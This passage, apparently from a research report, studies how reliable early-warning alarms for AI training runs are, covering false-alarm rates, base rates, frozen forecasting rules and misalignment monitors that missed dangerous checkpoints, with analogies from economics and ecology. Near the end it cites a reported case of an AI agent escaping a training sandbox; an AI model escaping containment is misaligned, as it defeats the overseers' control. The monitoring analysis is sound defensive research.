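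If this is right, the rule failed because the signal's normal level had moved while the threshold stayed at zero. The same could happen to an internal alarm when a team changes the optimizer or the model's architecture. A signal that was well below its threshold in healthy runs might then be just under it.

Another defense is that the indicators correctly signaled weakness but wrongly signaled a recession. Some evidence supports this. Industrial production peaked in September 2022 and fell 0.4% over the next 23 months, and four of the leading index's ten components concern manufacturing. But the Conference Board's own coincident index rose 1.1% in the second half of 2023, faster than in the first half. The weakness seems to have been mostly confined to industry.

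Similarly, if an alarm went off and no misaligned answers followed, the team might say the alarm had detected a weaker tendency toward misalignment. This could well be true, but the team would have to define that tendency before the run and then measure it. Otherwise it could explain away any false alarm.

An alarm also needs a deadline. In 2024, when the recession predicted by the yield curve was overdue, one person told NBC Los Angeles that the curve's failure so far "doesn't mean it's going to be wrong forever". Another recession will come eventually, so a warning without a deadline can never be wrong. For a training alarm, the team should state in advance how many steps may pass without the predicted change before it counts the alarm as false.

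Even with clear definitions, these records cover very few recessions. A signal that catches eight out of eight could still have a true detection rate as low as 69% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The three-month version has inverted before seven recessions and given two false alarms, in 1966 and 2022. That makes 78% of its alarms correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97%. This calculation assumes that recessions are independent and that the economy doesn't change over time, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

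### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an alarm detects 90% of harmful changes, goes off in 5% of harmless runs, and one run in twenty turns harmful. In 2,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Of the 185 alarms, 90 are right, or 49%. The false-alarm rate is low, but harmless runs are so common that they produce slightly more alarms than the harmful ones do. The result depends heavily on how common harmful runs are:

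| Share of runs that turn harmful | Alarms that are right | Chance of harm when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.01% |

If one run in twenty is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs with a 5% false-alarm rate, 49% of its alarms are correct. Catching every harmful run would raise that share only to 51%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. When harmful runs are rare, reducing false alarms therefore makes alarms more reliable than catching the remaining harmful runs does.

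Experimenters usually make harmful runs common on purpose, to have enough to study. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, 24 of 36 finetuning runs turned dangerous. A developer whose ordinary finetuning data is mostly harmless should expect a much smaller share of its alarms to be correct than in such a test, even if the monitor works equally well. The developer would need a separate estimate of how often its own runs go wrong, which may be the hardest number to get.

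### From checkpoints to runs

A monitor can raise a false alarm at every checkpoint. If it flags 2% of safe checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 13 checkpoints is 1 − 0.98¹³, or 23%. With 100 checkpoints it is 87%. To keep the chance at 5% over 13 checkpoints, the team would have to lower the false alarm rate per checkpoint to about 0.4%.

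Errors at neighboring checkpoints are rarely independent, since the weights change only a little between them. If a harmless run either sets off the monitor at every checkpoint or never does, a 2% rate per checkpoint is also a 2% rate per run. The true rate per run will usually be somewhere between 2% and 23%, and finding it requires counting how many harmless runs set off the monitor.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor had this 2% false alarm rate and tested 13 checkpoints per run, but it raised no false alarms in the 12 harmless runs. If false alarms had occurred at random on 2% of safe checkpoints, the chance of this result would have been only about 4%. Instead, they clustered in runs that later turned dangerous.

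Requiring two flagged checkpoints in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning by one checkpoint. If errors are independent between checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm over 13 checkpoints would drop from 23% to about 0.5%. It would drop much less if high readings tend to persist, so a team should test the improvement on harmless runs before relying on it.

### What zero false alarms can show

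If an alarm has a true false-alarm rate of *f*, the chance that it gives no false alarms in *n* independent negative runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no false alarms. For more than about 20 runs, this rate is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Negative runs with no false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
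|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The clean record on 12 runs is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of 22%. If one run in twenty turned harmful, fewer than one in five alarms from a monitor with that rate would be correct, even if it detected every harmful run. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no false alarms, or 93 runs with one.

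The runs also have to be independent. The 12 harmless runs came from only four combinations of model and dataset, with three random seeds each. If the three seeds always behave alike, the runs effectively provide only four observations, and the highest plausible false-alarm rate rises to 53%. A team with enough compute for 60 negative runs would therefore learn more from 60 different datasets with one seed each than from ten datasets with six seeds each.

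### Which runs count as negative

Some alarms look false only because the run ended too soon. If Xu had stopped the slowest SCAN run at step 100,000, its alarm would have looked false, because the network didn't grok until around step 115,000. A team should count an alarm as false only if the run continued past the alarm's expiry date, and should record shorter runs as undecided.

Stopping a run because the alarm went off causes the same problem. If the team always intervenes, it never finds out which alarms were false. A training team can avoid this by saving a copy of the model when the alarm goes off and letting that copy continue under the original settings. Economists don't have this option when a central bank responds to a warning by cutting interest rates, which may prevent the recession.

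In other runs, the event is impossible. For example, a one-layer transformer can't form the usual induction head, which needs two layers. The commutator defect rose and RankMe collapsed on some tasks that networks never learned. Alarms in such runs are informative because they show that the signal can appear even when the network can't learn the skill. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because a one-layer network differs from a two-layer one in many ways, any of which could keep the signal low.

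A team can also build a negative run that matches a harmful one as closely as possible, changing only what is expected to cause the behavior. Nghiem and colleagues did this with safety-conscious sports stories, and Costa and Vicente did it with secure code.

False alarms would probably be hardest to avoid on near misses, where a model comes close to a behavioral change but doesn't show one. For example, an alarm with a low threshold on the toxic persona feature would go off for Wang and colleagues' models finetuned on 5% incorrect data. A developer may not mind that false alarm, because a dataset with 5% bad advice may be worth inspecting anyway.

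A developer's ordinary past runs are the most realistic source of negatives, and they also show how common harmful runs are. But someone has to grade the final models thoroughly, because an undetected harmful run would make a correct alarm look false.

Papers should report false-alarm rates separately for each kind of negative run. If an alarm goes off in none of 40 runs on ordinary math and in five of ten near misses, the pooled rate is 10%, but a different mix of the two kinds of run could have given anything from 0% to 50%.

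### Selecting systems that collapsed

Ecologists and climate scientists studying critical slowing down, the slower recovery and larger fluctuations that may come before an abrupt change, have long lacked data on systems that did not change abruptly. Much of the early evidence came from historical collapses, such as lakes that turned murky or climates that shifted. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued that selecting systems because they collapsed makes the warning signals look more reliable than they are.

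They compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a prosecutor argues that, since few innocent people would match the evidence, a person who does match is probably guilty. But if the police searched a large database, they may have found many innocent people who match. Similarly, even if a collapsing lake is very likely to show the signal, a lake that shows the signal may not be likely to collapse.

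Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse only by chance, with no gradual loss of stability to detect. Among the systems that did collapse, common warning statistics had a higher false positive rate. A ball in a basin illustrates why. To cross the ridge by chance, the ball usually needs several pushes in the same direction. Just before it crosses, it drifts away from the bottom and each position is similar to the last, so variance and autocorrelation tend to rise even though the basin hasn't flattened.

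A researcher who studies only the networks that grokked could make the same mistake. If random variation between seeds helps determine which networks generalize, the successful runs may share fluctuations that look like a warning. The researcher would need the unsuccessful runs to find out how often such fluctuations occur in networks that never generalize.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed the evidence and found both missed warnings and false alarms. In one model of a prey population, variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes the prey out. In another, variance and autocorrelation both rise although the population declines smoothly, without an abrupt change. They also describe a model with adults, juveniles and predators in which the signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only if the random disturbances affected the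 juveniles alone. So even when slowing down occurs, a team that measures the wrong part of the system can miss it.

The review's strongest positive cases are experiments. Researchers pushed yeast and cyanobacteria toward collapse in the laboratory and saw the expected slowing. Another group added a predator to a lake to trigger a sudden change and used a neighboring lake as a control.

### Seizures and beehives

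Epileptic seizures offer many more events than lakes do. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. At about 1,650 sites, they compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before each seizure with those in the rest of the recording, which served as negatives. They excluded the hour after each seizure began.

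They then shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures 19 times. A site passed only if the real seizure times gave a stronger result than all 19 shuffled versions. About one site in seven passed, but at most of these the indicators pointed to faster recovery before a seizure, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Evidence of slowing remained in two or three patients, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm and often changed in similar ways far from any seizure.

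Several earlier studies, however, had reported slowing down around seizures, and in 2020 Matias Maturana and colleagues found it in much longer recordings from 14 patients. In their data the indicators rose and fell over hours to days, and seizure risk was related to these slow cycles combined with abnormal bursts of brain activity. Wilkat and colleagues' recordings averaged about three days per patient, so they could have missed longer cycles. The results may be compatible if slowing down indicates which days have a higher risk but not which hours precede a seizure.

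The most direct test of false alarms comes from beehives. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with *Varroa* mites and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

The study first tested whether a warning was possible in principle. Three mathematical models of a bee colony all predicted slowing down before collapse. But in simulations of one model, a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however frequent the measurements. With 10,000 days of data, a signal became detectable after around 1,600 days, which is too long to be useful to a beekeeper.

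In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose over time, particularly in the infested ones. Anyone who had studied only the five that collapsed might have reported a successful warning. The comparison with the healthy hives gave these AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Trend used as the signal | Daily temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
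| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Average temperature did best, though using it requires no theory of tipping points. Proverbio and colleagues then chose the threshold on this signal that best separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived, and counted an alarm only if the signal stayed past the threshold for at least five days. With the 20-minute data, the alarm went off in all five hives that collapsed, at a median date of September 20, and in all five that survived, at a median date of September 23. With the daily data, it went off in three of the collapsing hives and all five surviving ones. These errors occurred even though the threshold was chosen on the same ten hives, which should have made the alarm look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

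Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful to beekeepers. Its usefulness depends on the cost of treating a healthy hive. An alarm that goes off in every hive is no more useful than a fixed plan to treat them all in September.

### What carries over to training

All the hives cooled in autumn, whether they were healthy or not. An internal signal may likewise change in every training run because it follows the schedule, such as a learning-rate warm-up or decay. Harmless runs on the same schedule would reveal this. Average temperature worked well for the hives even though it is a simple measure, which is a reason to also test an internal signal against plain training loss on negative runs, where a more sophisticated measure may have more ways to raise a false alarm.

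Other problems are much less severe in training than in ecology. Ecologists rarely know exactly when a system collapsed, and the bee researchers had to use temperature as a rough proxy for colony strength. A training team can measure the weights and activations exactly and grade as many answers as its budget allows. It can also start a harmful run and a harmless one from identical weights, which is impossible with bee colonies. Boettiger and Hastings noted that replicated experiments avoid the selection problem entirely, because the experimenter chooses the systems before knowing which will collapse.

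Many teams can collect 59 or more negatives from short finetuning runs. A large pretraining run, however, may happen only once. Much like the economists, its developer has few past cases, which differ in important ways, and will have to count false alarms on smaller models instead. This is risky because the misalignment monitor's calibration on smaller models failed completely on one of the two larger models tested.

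## Testing a frozen rule on new runs

A false-alarm count can mislead if the team chose the alarm's threshold after looking at the same runs. A team can prevent this by freezing its rule, which means fixing the signal, the threshold and the forecast before starting the training runs that will test it. Economists have good reason to value such tests, because leading indicators with excellent records have often missed the next recession.

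### The leading index without hindsight

Statistical agencies revise many economic figures for months or years after first publishing them, and the publishers of the composite leading index sometimes replace its components. A study that compares today's version of the index with past recessions therefore uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, used the provisional figures available in each month and fitted their forecasting equation only to earlier data. The forecasts were substantially worse. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, the revised index helped predict industrial production, but the version available at the time did not.

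Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's record was partly the result of choosing components that fitted past business cycles. McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked at the Conference Board, found little sign of deliberate fitting and attributed most changes to better data, discontinued series and new research. They also found that the index as originally published improved forecasts of growth in the coincident index, which it was designed to lead. But they acknowledged that a change of components in 1996 removed two false signals from the index's history.

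### A frozen model and the recession of 1990

Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, describe a public test of a forecasting model. They fitted the model to data from January 1959 to September 1988 and released its forecasts every month from May 1989. The model used seven leading indicators, chosen from a list of 55, to predict the growth of a coincident index over the next six months. It also gave the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later.

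On the data used to build it, the model looked reliable. It put the probability of recession below 25% in 251 months, and only four of those forecasts turned out to be for recession months. Its growth forecasts then did even better on new data, until the middle of 1990:

| When the model made the forecasts | Average error, in percentage points of annual growth |
|---|---|
| January 1962 to September 1988 (data used to build it) | 2.3 |
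| October 1988 to April 1990 | 1.1 |
| May 1990 to April 1991 | 5.0 |

No recession began during the first 19 months of Stock and Watson's test on new data. If they had stopped then, they could have reported success without having tested the model on the event it was meant to predict.

The economy peaked in July 1990. In August, the model forecast that the coincident index would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but the index fell at a rate of 7.3%. Using data through June, the model had estimated only a 5% chance of recession for each month from August to February. It estimated a 28% chance that a recession was already under way with October's data and an 80% chance with November's, so it detected the recession only after several months.

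Stock and Watson then looked for the cause. A much looser definition of recession would have raised the September forecast only from 3% to 13%. Later data revisions typically changed the growth forecasts by less than 0.4 percentage points. Indexes with far fewer fitted parameters failed about as badly, so overfitting wasn't the main problem either. They concluded that they had chosen the wrong indicators.

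Several of the seven were based on interest rates, which had been strong warning signs before earlier recessions because tight monetary policy had preceded them. One month before the peaks of 1973, 1980 and 1981, the ten-year rate was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points below the one-year rate, but in July 1990 it was 0.4 points above. The 1990 recession came instead with falling consumer confidence and the threat of war in the Persian Gulf. Almost all of the 45 indicators Stock and Watson examined performed poorly.

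They had also built a second index without interest rates. On the old data, its typical error was 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the main index. From October 1988 to August 1990, the second index did better, with an error of 2.6 points against 3.4, so someone who chose between the two by past accuracy would have picked the less accurate one for that period.

### Different indicators in 2001

In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson (2003) found that several indicators that had worked in 1990 failed in the next recession, so giving those indicators more weight was not a reliable remedy. The table compares forecasts about six months ahead from single indicators with a simple benchmark. A value below 1 means the indicator had a smaller average squared error than the benchmark.

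| Indicator | Around the 1990 recession | Around the 2001 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Consumer expectations | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Gap between long-term and short-term interest rates | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Stock prices | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The benchmark assumes constant growth in the first column and uses past output in the second. Building permits and consumer expectations did well in 1990 and badly in 2001, while the interest-rate gap did badly in 1990 and well in 2001. Stock and Watson attribute this to the recessions having different causes, since the 2001 recession began with companies cutting investment in information technology. Averaging the forecasts from all 37 indicators beat the benchmark, but only by about 5%.

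Professional forecasters did no better. In late 2000, their median forecast for the first quarter of 2001 was growth of 3.3% a year, with an 11% chance of a decline, but output fell by 0.6%. In the last quarter of 2001, they put the chance of a decline at 82%, but output grew by 2.7%.

A misalignment monitor could fail in the same way on a new kind of dataset, and testing it with more seeds on the old dataset wouldn't reveal this. Test runs for a frozen rule should differ from the calibration runs in the ways that future runs are likely to.

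### Thirty models with different seeds

Howe carried out the fullest test of this kind on language models, using 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The models learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it, except where a passage repeated earlier text. Howe varied the distance between the two copies because a pilot run had shown that models could exploit a fixed distance without forming induction heads.

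The event occurred when a model predicted repeated text at least 2 nats better than new text in two consecutive evaluations. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. It preceded the event by 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975. The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.995.

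Howe had planned to compare this signal with training loss by rank correlation alone. The best loss threshold matched the signal's rank correlation and was worse only on lead, giving a median warning of 50 steps and, in the worst case, coming 25 steps late. Howe therefore reports the planned comparison as a failed prediction and now gives rank correlation and lead together. A third candidate, the slight improvement in copying before the main jump, did not predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

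### Forecasting an interval

A forecast without a margin of error is hard to test, so Howe used the alarm to predict a range of steps in which the event would occur. The simplest forecast is that the event will come 975 steps after the alarm. Howe measured the errors of this forecast in the first 15 runs and used them to set the margin with split-conformal prediction.

The method uses a margin large enough to have covered the desired share of past runs. With 15 runs and a target of 90%, the standard formula sets the margin to the largest of their errors. If a new run is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16. It has a one in 16 chance of being the largest, so the interval should contain the event at least 15 times in 16.

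The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. For example, an alarm at step 5,500 would give a forecast of steps 6,325 to 6,625. Without any measurement from the run, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 events. The internal signal therefore made the forecast much more precise, at least in these runs, which all had the same settings.

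### Blind tests on changed settings

Howe next froze the threshold and the interval, posted them in a public repository with timestamps, and only then trained new models under changed settings. Each set of runs was scored once. The third test used a revised rule, which Howe froze in the same way:

| Change | Forecast | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model and fewer repetitions | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
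| New artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The first two results are good evidence that the rule did not depend on one model width or one set of word statistics. Nine out of ten is what a 90% interval should achieve. But the samples are small. A perfect score on ten runs is compatible with true coverage as low as 74%, and on five runs with coverage as low as 55%. Each test also changed only one or two settings, and none changed the capability.

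### Runs built to trigger false alarms

All 30 original models learned to copy, so Howe had to train new models that couldn't. Ten trained on the same language without repeated passages, so they had nothing to copy. Another five had only one layer, which is too few for the usual induction head. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form even without repetition and cause false alarms. The head didn't form, because in this language the token before the current one helps prediction only when text repeats. The highest score in any of the ten runs was 0.061, well below the threshold, so these runs were an easy test for false alarms.

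Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended partly on the previous token, even without repetition. This made a previous-token head useful for something other than copying. The simple alarm went off between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs where copying was impossible.

The new alarm required both the previous-token head and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Each signal alone gave false alarms, but the combination gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying was possible, it ranked the models perfectly by when they would learn to copy, and it went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand. Howe had specified this combination before the test, so it was not fitted to the failures.

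The trap language is probably a better guide to real training than the first language. In English, the word after "of" depends heavily on the word before "of", so looking at previous tokens helps a model predict the next one whether or not text repeats. The combined rule is partly behavioral, so a team that uses it has to measure copying during training and should check how much the internal signal adds.

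Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and this bound applies only to runs like these.

### From a fixed lead to a ratio

The fixed lead of 975 steps still held after two changes of settings, but Howe suspected that it would not hold after every change. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A lead of 975 steps would become about 2,200, and the original interval would end more than 1,000 steps before the event.

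Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm had typically gone off at 84.3% of the time to the event. The revised forecast therefore puts the event at about 1.19 (1/0.843) times the alarm step. The ratio held across event times that differed by a factor of three. Howe had found it after seeing the data, so it was tested again in the third blind test in the table, where the five ratios were between 1.160 and 1.226.

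The revised rule works across more settings but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is 1,375 steps instead of 300. That is nearly as wide as the range of events in the original 30 runs. The rule's limits roughly match the lowest and highest ratios in the 80 earlier runs, so covering five new events was not a demanding test. A team with many runs at one setting would do better to calibrate a fixed lead for that setting and use the ratio only when the pace of training changes.

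### Grokking forecasters that failed

Howe's earlier work on grokking is part of the reason for this caution. It covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. One forecaster that combined several internal measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay before generalization. On a further set of new runs, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

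The forecaster failed when Howe trained it only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions that changed the timing of grokking. Some of these interventions held the overall size of the weights at a level where ordinary networks never generalize. The forecaster had used weight size to avoid false alarms, so it gave no warning when it should have. An alarm based on weight size alone also no longer gave advance warning. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

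Howe repaired the forecaster by using knowledge of the mechanism, combining the simple probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that grokking was possible. This rule gave 12,400 steps of warning despite the interventions and missed no events. However, thresholds fitted on either kind of task did not work on the other.

Some networks in the modular arithmetic runs had formed much of the right internal structure but were blocked from generalizing. These networks gave a stronger signal of progress than the successful networks did before grokking. No forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5% on these runs and still be useful.

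In the most dramatic failure, a probe that needed no labels appeared to warn of grokking 34,200 steps in advance and passed an initial validation. In a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs that could not generalize. Howe found that the probe mostly detected the intervention rather than the approach of grokking. The initial validation could not reveal this because the interventions were related to the timing of grokking in those runs.

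### What a shared pace contributes

An alarm can correlate highly with an event even if it measures nothing specific to that event. Some runs may learn everything a little faster than others. An unlucky starting point could delay two milestones by similar proportions, so the first would predict the second without causing it.

If the overall pace varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 7%, and each milestone also varies independently by 1%, the correlation between any two milestones is 7² / (7² + 1²), or 0.98. Howe found about the same correlation for the previous-token head, and Howe's event times varied by close to 7%. The step at which a model learned some unrelated pattern could therefore predict copying equally well.

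Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found direct evidence that the stages of a training run share a pace. Across seeds, the lengths of successive stages correlated at 0.89, so a run that was slow in one stage was usually slow in the next. A shared pace would also explain why a ratio worked for Howe when a fixed number of steps did not. If a lower learning rate doubles the length of every stage, the alarm step and the event step both double, and their ratio stays the same.

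An alarm that only measures the pace of training can give a useful date if the team knows that the event will happen. It can't show whether the event will happen, because training also moves at some pace in a run where copying is impossible. To check whether a precursor is only measuring pace, a team could track several unrelated milestones that occur at about the same point in training. If they predict the event as well as the precursor does, the precursor is only measuring pace. In Howe's runs, the early improvement in copying had almost no correlation with the event, so at least one earlier change failed as a measure of pace, though it may just have been too noisy.

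### A clock for public models

Dong tested a similar ratio on public models. In Dong's theory, a circuit forms when all its missing parts happen to align at once, and each missing part multiplies the average wait by a roughly constant factor. The average wait for a circuit should then be a fixed multiple of the average wait for its first part.

For each of five Pythia models, Dong estimated when the best previous-token head and the best induction head reached a score of 0.5. The induction head typically took 1.241 times as long. Dong froze this ratio and used it to forecast the induction head's timing from the previous-token head's in six other Pythia models. All six forecasts were within the 25% margin set in advance, and the median error was 5%. A model from another family, OLMo-1B, had a ratio of 1.244. Other thresholds and ways of estimating the timing gave median errors of 4.4% to 13.0%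 on the six models.

As a placebo, Dong tried forecasting from 200 randomly chosen heads. Their error was 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head in the same comparison. This rules out that any head would work. It doesn't rule out that the previous-token head predicts well only because different parts of the model develop at a shared pace, since most random heads probably have no clear milestone that could be timed. A stricter placebo would use heads that reliably form for some other purpose.

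The theory doesn't explain the 5% error. It describes average waits, and Dong argues that individual waits are close to memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting doesn't help predict the time remaining. If the two waits were independent and memoryless, only about 13% of individual runs would come within 25% of the predicted ratio. The accuracy has to come from something else, such as a pace shared by both waits in a run.

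It may also come from the spacing of the checkpoints. In Howe's Pythia measurements, the previous-token score was still below 0.5 at the last public checkpoint before copying jumped, and the next checkpoint came after about twice as many tokens. Dong estimated the crossing dates by interpolating between checkpoints. If both crossings fall between these two checkpoints, the estimated dates can differ by at most a factor of two, and a guess in the middle would be off by at most about 40%.

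The Pythia models that Howe examined all learned to copy after about the same number of tokens, so an important baseline for Dong's clock is to predict the same token count for every Pythia model. Howe trained 30 models because public models with a single run per setting can't show whether an internal signal explains differences between runs.

Dong's most convincing early forecast used only the previous-token score at step 512, when copying was still at its starting level in every model. It also placed all six events within the 25% margin, with a median error of 12.8%.

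### Forecasting from the training settings

A team may be able to predict the date before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch and context sizes, where the context size is the number of tokens in each training sequence. They dated the event to the start of the rise in the induction score and fitted this formula:

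*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*U* is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the context size. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

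The formula's predicted number of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed number. This is partly arithmetic, because the number of tokens is *U* × *B* × *C*, so the prediction and the observation both include the batch and context sizes, which varied greatly between models. A more informative result is that Aoyama and colleagues found little variation between seeds when they repeated six combinations of settings with three seeds each.

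Training data can also determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared in the context and how reliably the same token followed it again. If "Vera" keeps reappearing but "Lindqvist" rarely follows, copying the earlier text doesn't help predict the next token. In the 60 models they trained for this test, induction heads didn't form when either frequency or reliability was too low, and reliability mattered more. Induction heads also didn't form in models trained on ordinary text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. These settings would be a good source of negative runs.

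A forecast based on a run's settings is hard for an internal alarm to beat. In Howe's 30 runs, a constant forecast of step 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, or about 13%. Using the previous-token head reduced the largest error to about 150 steps, but only after roughly 85% of the time before the change had passed. Someone scheduling evaluations might prefer the rougher forecast because it is available from the start, but it requires earlier runs at the same settings or a formula that is accurate for those settings. The internal signal is most useful for showing whether a particular run is ahead of or behind that forecast.

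### From small models to a frontier run

The largest training runs differ from these experiments in ways that affect every step of the test. For example, researchers knew the precursor of induction heads before they tried to forecast them, but nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most of the capabilities that worry developers. Howe's method can test a precursor only after someone has proposed one.

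The formation of induction heads may also fail to predict more complex skills. Dong tracked how well Pythia models could infer a labeling rule from a few examples in the prompt. The 410-million-parameter model learned this after about 3,900 steps and the 1-billion-parameter model after about 3,800, roughly five times as long as their induction heads took to form. The 160-million-parameter model needed about 12,400 steps, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned it in 143,000 steps. An alarm based on induction heads would have been false for the smallest model, and no single ratio between the two times would have fitted the other three.

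A developer usually trains its largest model once. A single outcome can't show whether a 90% interval covers 90% of events, and there are no earlier runs of the same size to set the interval's width. The developer has to calibrate the rule on smaller models and assume that it carries over. This assumption looks reasonable for the timing of induction heads, which did not depend on model size, but not for the labeling skill. The developer could partly address this by comparing early milestones in the large run with those in the small ones, to see whether the large run is fast or slow for its settings. It would need to test that adjustment on models of intermediate size before relying on it.

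Large runs also lack negatives. Developers could build blocked runs with small models, and Howe considers a library of such runs the most useful part of the work to adopt. The library would also need trap runs, in which the suspected precursor has another use. This may be normal in a general language model, where one component can serve many tasks.

Finally, developers often change the training recipe, sometimes in the middle of a run. Suppose an alarm goes off at step 10,000 and the ratio predicts the event at step 11,900, with an upper limit of 13,600. If the team halves the learning rate at the alarm and the remaining 1,900 steps stretch by the factor of 2.27 that Howe measured, the event will come at about step 14,300, past the upper limit. Changing the model can affect an alarm even more. The trait-based misalignment monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger Qwen model. Howe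 recommends testing the alarm again after any change that could alter the pace of training. A team with only one large run would have to make the same change in smaller models first and test the alarm there.

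## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

When an alarm goes off, a team can grade more answers, save a copy of the model or stop the run. These responses differ greatly in the work and delay they cause, so an alarm can be reliable enough to justify grading more answers but far too unreliable to justify stopping the run. Some responses also make the alarm less reliable, because they weaken the relation between the signal and the behavior.

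### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth acting on. If *p* is the chance of the event given the alarm, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid and *C* is the cost of acting, it pays to act when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

So *p* has to be higher than *C*/*L*, the break-even probability. A fruit grower who can save a $10,000 crop from frost by spending $500 on heaters should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

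An alarm during a training run could trigger a fuller evaluation, a branch or a pause. The figures here are invented. A fuller evaluation means grading several thousand more answers. If the run has gone wrong, finding out now saves the team $200,000 of further training. Branching means saving a copy of the model and training it alongside the original without the suspect data, so the team has a clean version to continue with. A pause leaves the hardware idle for three days while people investigate. Pausing before the model's behavior changes avoids a larger loss, because a model that acts on real systems during training could also damage them.

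| Response | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability | Average gain per alarm if 49% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller evaluation | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% | $96,000 |
| Saving and branching | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10% | $78,000 |
| Three-day pause | $300,000 | $500,000 | 60% | −$55,000 |

The 49% figure comes from the earlier example, in which one run in twenty turned harmful. If only one run in 100 does, 15% of the same monitor's alarms are correct, which still justifies an evaluation or a branch. At one in 1,000, about 2% are correct, and only the evaluation is worth running. The gains from evaluating and branching can't be added together, because both avoid the same loss.

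An alarm is useful only if it changes what the team does. In the one-in-twenty example, a run without an alarm still has a 0.6% chance of harm. If the possible loss were $100 million instead of $500,000, the break-even probability for a pause would be 0.3%, so the team should pause and investigate every run, whether or not the alarm goes off. For the worst harms, nobody can estimate the loss to within a factor of 100, so the team probably can't use the rule to decide whether to pause. They can still use it to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a pause.

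Developers sometimes pause training even when it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI was therefore responding to an incident that had already happened, not to an early warning.

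### When the signal or the response comes too late

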